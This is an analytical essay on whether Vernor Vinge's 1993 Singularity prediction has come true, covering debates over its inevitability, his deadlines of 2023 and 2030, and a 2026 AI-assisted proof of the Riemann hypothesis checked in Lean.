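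Anders Sandberg, another participant in the 1998 discussion, made a better objection than the one about motives. He complained that people used the unknowable future to end a conversation, much as believers do by appealing to the will of God. His objection holds whether or not the forecast is right, because it concerns how people argue. It applies less to the line itself than to Vinge's talk of unknowability, because the line predicts what happens next.

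Yudkowsky's email shows how far an enthusiast for the Singularity could go. He no longer felt sure that superhuman minds would spare humanity, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change whether the probability of the bleak outcomes was 0 or 90 percent. This sounds more like faith than forecasting, but Yudkowsky thought he could weigh the arguments calmly because no answer could shake his commitment.

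Yudkowsky argued in the discussion that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge found this argument appealing and distrusted it for that reason. He pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies had paired a "Good Thing" with an "Inevitable Tide of Time", whether or not their claims were true. He added that such claims are sometimes true, and that people would have to watch events unfold.

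### Did Vinge make AI seem inevitable?

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think that Vinge did much to make advanced AI look inevitable. They divide participants in the debate about AI's future into skeptics and "transformationalists", who expect it to transform society. Strong transformationalists think this is bound to happen, while weak ones think it is only likely. Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in the 1993 paper: technological progress keeps accelerating, an intelligence explosion eventually follows, and the desire for a competitive advantage keeps people from stopping. They argue that these mechanisms "set the basic pattern" for later transformationalist arguments, including those of people who would never call themselves believers in the Singularity.

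Vinge's 1993 paper discusses hardware progress, the intelligence explosion and competition, but does not give them equal weight. Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of hardware and took the intelligence explosion from Good. His main addition was competition, which, as Fisher and Severini rightly point out, was missing from his 1983 column. They propose adding a "competition explosion" to the intelligence and speed explosions that the philosopher David Chalmers had described.

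Vinge himself called the Singularity "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible. In the next sentence he writes, "we are the initiators", and he adds that people have the freedom to set the starting conditions. He allowed that the technology might turn out not to work, but he thought that if it did, people could not prevent the Singularity, though they might still influence how it went.

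Vinge is a less clear-cut strong transformationalist than Fisher and Severini suggest. They contrast him with Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that "posthumanity" depends on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. But Vinge had already discussed the failure of both conditions in 1993, when he imagined hardware levelling off and machines that never woke up. By 1998 he was saying that he liked to treat the Singularity as one of several possible scenarios, which is the weak position by Fisher and Severini's definition.

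It is harder to show that later writers took the pattern from Vinge. Yudkowsky's account is evidence of Vinge's influence, but not of the 1993 paper's, and people can arrive at an argument about arms races without reading Vinge. Bariiev, for example, summarizes Vinge's claim that all the world's governments together could not stop the Singularity, and later argues that halting is "effectively impossible" because no state can risk letting its rivals get ahead. This argument is very close to Vinge's, but Bariiev's cited source for it is Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI.

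Fisher and Severini also warn that believing a race is inevitable can help cause it. A government or company convinced that someone will build superhuman AI regardless has a strong reason to try to be first. The 1993 line could encourage this belief when people quote it without the question that follows, of whether such progress is avoidable.

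## Has the prediction come true?

One part of the prediction has failed, and the rest is either still open or hard to judge. Vinge made four claims in the 1993 paper, with different deadlines.

| Claim | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People will have the means to create superhuman intelligence (abstract) | March 2023 | Depends on what counts as "means" |
| Someone will create it (body) | March 2023 | Failed |
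| It would be surprising before 2005 or after 2030 (body) | End of 2030 | Right about 2005, with four years left to run |
| The human era will end shortly after (abstract) | None of its own | Not yet due |

Vinge gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. A fixed date such as 2030 doesn't move forward each time somebody repeats the prediction, as "within thirty years" does. Vinge's paper still contains two deadlines, 2023 and 2030. They don't conflict, because he expected the prediction to come true by the first and would be surprised if it took longer than the second. Later in the paper he wishes he could view these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", so he may have been thinking of a date around 2013.

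Boys Who Cried AI, an archive that considered the prediction settled in 2023, was therefore right about the second claim but judged the last two too early.

### Did Vinge move his date?

Vinge died on 20 March 2024, almost a year after the thirty years ran out. He had kept to 2030 for at least 25 years. Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (April 2009) quoted him as saying he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by then. That October, McCauley (2009) read him the 1993 line in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* and asked whether we were still on track. Vinge said we were, citing the range of years rather than the thirty-year forecast. He told an AI conference the same thing in 2010, and gave 2030 again in Ottinger's *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (2011).

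Vinge attached two conditions to his forecast. He told McCauley that he would amend it to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war. In *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), an interview for the consulting firm Roland Berger's magazine, he said he would be surprised if it had not come true by 2030 "if such a development is possible". The first condition is reasonable, since a nuclear war would stop almost any technology. The second is consistent with the 1993 paper, in which he allowed that machines might never wake up, but it also gives his defenders an easy excuse if the forecast has not come true by 2030.

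Simple arithmetic shows that Vinge could reasonably stand by his prediction in 2018. Suppose that in 1993 he gave a 90 percent chance that the Singularity would come between 2005 and 2030, spread evenly over those years, with 5 percent for anything earlier and 5 percent for later or never. By April 2018 about half of that period had passed without a Singularity. That alone would have raised the chance of missing 2030 from 5 percent to about 10 percent, so he could still have said he would be surprised if it hadn't happened by then. By December 2026 the same calculation, which leaves out everything that has happened in AI, gives about 26 percent.

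Vinge did change his view of what would follow superhuman intelligence. In 1993 he wrote that we would be in the Post-Human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it arrived. By 2010 he thought the best comparison might be the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, and he imagined a similar variety of minds appearing over decades. In 2018 he told Roland Berger that the transition could take anywhere from a few hours to decades. If it takes decades, superhuman intelligence could arrive on schedule in 2030 and the human era could still last into the 2050s, much later than the "shortly after" he predicted in 1993.

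### Did people have the means by 2023?

In March 2023, nobody had a superhuman system or a proven method for building one. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, about two weeks before the symposium's thirtieth anniversary, and the model still made many elementary mistakes. If "means" requires a finished system or a proven method, the first claim failed along with the second.

But people can have the means to do something before they do it. The United States arguably had the means to reach the Moon some years before it landed there in 1969, though it still had to build and test the equipment. The leading AI models of 2026 are, like GPT-4, large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. If developers reach superhuman intelligence by enlarging and refining such systems, it will be fair to say that they had the means in 2023 and lacked only chips, money and a few years of work, but not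 if they need a fundamentally new idea. On this reading, nobody can judge whether the abstract's first sentence was right until someone has built a superhuman mind and can say what it took.

### Does the Riemann proof count?

The verdict also depends on how much a superhuman mind must be able to do. Programs have beaten the best human chess players for decades, but this is not generally considered to fulfill Vinge's prediction. In his 2007 talk, Vinge described the Singularity as the creation of beings that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and he used the same words in 2010. No system has met this demanding standard.

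The most striking evidence so far comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge said he had found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

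Headlines differed on who deserved credit for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits the AI, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, credits the mathematician. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he thought two ideas could be combined. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end of the proof. A round-up of reactions by Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts these months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which its AI had produced from a single prompt.

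The proof by Alpöge and Claude is the best available case that Vinge's prediction has come true, but it is not enough. Together they did what mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years, and Vinge would not have needed to divide the credit between them, because he counted human-machine teams as a route to superhuman intelligence. But in 1993 he also thought that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he did not conclude that the Singularity had arrived. A team that is better than anyone at number theory may be no better than other people at running a company or writing a novel.

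The proof does offer a small example of what Vinge meant by a world beyond our understanding. Written out for people to read, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, whom Torres cites, expected mathematicians to accept it before anyone understood it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that distilling its ideas will take years, which implies that people can do it. People also chose the problem, guided the work and decided how to check the result, so this doesn't look like the end of the human era.

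### Is the world past the "event horizon"?

In February 2025 Elon Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Both men run companies that build AI and benefit if people think it is advancing fast. The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary beyond which nothing can return, and someone falling through it might notice nothing at the time. The metaphor therefore implies that the singularity is inevitable, not that superhuman intelligence already exists, and inevitability is very hard to test. Vinge thought in 1993 that competition had already made the Singularity inevitable if it was possible at all, so by his reasoning people had crossed the horizon by then.

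The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman quotes both statements and rejects them in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He grants that some AI systems improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But none of them keeps improving without people, which he thinks a singularity requires. He compares the problem to making life in a laboratory, where chemists can produce many of a cell's components but cannot get them to sustain one another.

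The comparison is a useful reminder that having the parts is not the same as having the whole, but it gives little reason to think that AI is as hard to build as a living cell. Klainerman also argues that AI systems only get better at objectives people give them, and he asks what the objective would be for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. By the same reasoning, humans could not have discovered either, because natural selection favored only survival and reproduction. His observation that nobody has demonstrated self-sustaining improvement is more convincing, but it counts against Good's intelligence explosion more than against Vinge's 1993 prediction. The first sentence of that prediction requires only the means to create a superhuman mind, not one that improves itself.

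Klainerman's other test is whether AI can invent concepts. He contrasts Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions. Galois's idea transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. The test is fair because Vinge's definition includes every creative dimension. Klainerman was writing in October, before the Riemann proof, which may not change his mind. Until people have understood its 17 million lines, nobody can say whether they contain a new idea as important as Galois's or a vast combination of existing ones.

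He had less reason to call Jacob Tsimerman's forecast irresponsible. In July 2026 Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. The forecast could still be wrong, but it looks much more reasonable after November.

The economist John Quiggin (2026) raises a different objection in *The Singularity has been postponed*, joking that superhuman AI is like fusion power, always twenty years away. Most of the post reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, in which he noted that computing was advancing rapidly while little else was. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and his review copy had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken in his great-grandfather's day.

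This is a good point about the speed of change, since a superhuman mathematician would not by itself make mail delivery faster. But an argument from 2005 can't establish what AI could do in 2026. The joke that fusion is always twenty years away also fits AI forecasters as a group better than it fits Vinge, because his date stayed at 2030, which is now four years away.

If the Singularity happens, people may not agree on when. Vinge's notes for a 2005 talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, describe a slow transition whose beginning and end might both be debated. In his 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, he thought people would have the most room to argue if humanity and its networks together became a superhuman being. A headline from a few years later, Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens, it will be "very obvious"*, makes him sound more certain. The two views are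 compatible if he meant different routes to the Singularity. A mathematician working with an AI model is closer to the route he thought people would argue about.

### How did his smaller forecasts do?

Vinge also listed symptoms that people should see before the Singularity. These are easier to judge than the main prediction because several should have appeared by now.

Vinge expected critics of machine intelligence to have "good press" for a while, and they did. In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report, the psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted it would happen within a couple of centuries. Vinge also thought the idea of a singularity would grow more prominent until it became commonplace. In September 2026, according to Klainerman, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon accused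 AI companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and risking human extinction. His posts drew more than 170 million views within days, and politicians began to discuss federal oversight.

Vinge predicted that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs. Proving famous theorems is about as high-level as work gets, and Klainerman reports that many young mathematicians wonder whether their careers still make sense. In a 2008 essay, Vinge borrowed an image from Robin Hanson, in which the tasks that only humans can do were once a continent and have shrunk to an archipelago. Asked in the same essay whether computers will ever be as smart as humans, Vinge answered, "Yes, but only briefly." Hanson's image fits the evidence better, because machines have caught up with people one task at a time. They passed people at chess long ago and are still behind at other things. Vinge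 also predicted true technological unemployment, but worry among mathematicians is not evidence that it has arrived.

Vinge was probably right that software would lag behind hardware. The science journalist John Horgan, writing in the 2008 report, estimated that the brain performs about 10 quadrillion operations per second. The fastest supercomputer passed that speed in 2011, fifteen years before the Riemann proof. But the neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that the brain's real computing power might be many orders of magnitude greater, in which case the hardware may still not have caught up.

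Vinge did not foresee which route would lead. In 2009 he told McCauley that pure AI had been "in eclipse" while small networked devices were doing extremely well, though he thought the supercomputers of the 2010s might produce some surprises. Neural networks began their rapid rise about three years later. This hardly counts against him, since he expected the leading route to change from year to year.

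The signs of failure Vinge described in 2007, such as falling demand for faster hardware, have not appeared. Instead, in 2026 OpenAI reportedly used up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Vinge's forecast that researchers would be surprised by their own creation has only partly come true. In the 1993 paper he imagined them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters", which is a fair description of how people now train neural networks. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had unintentionally produced a new mathematical result in the attempt. But Vinge meant a surprise that set off the Singularity. In his 2008 essay, which Gizmodo quotes, a single experiment works and transforms the world within hours. Nothing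 like that has happened, and the Riemann proof took months of deliberate work.

### What can one forecast show?

The outcome in 2030 will be only limited evidence of Vinge's judgment. Suppose he was equally likely to be a careful forecaster, who is wrong 10 percent of the time when he says he would be surprised, or a careless one, who is wrong half the time. If superhuman intelligence has not arrived by the end of 2030, the odds that he was careless rise to five to one. If it has, the odds that he was careful rise only to 1.8 to one, because a careless forecaster would also have been right half the time. Vinge's five later statements repeating the date do not improve his record, because the same event will settle them all.

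Fame also distorts the comparison, because forecasts whose dates have clearly passed, such as Good's for the twentieth century, are less interesting to quote. So many people have predicted when thinking machines would arrive that someone was likely to name a year that looked plausible in 2026, even by luck. Vinge's smaller forecasts are better evidence of his skill because he made them separately and some could have failed on their own. But several are too vague to fail outright; for example, he did not say how many high-level jobs machines would take, or by when.
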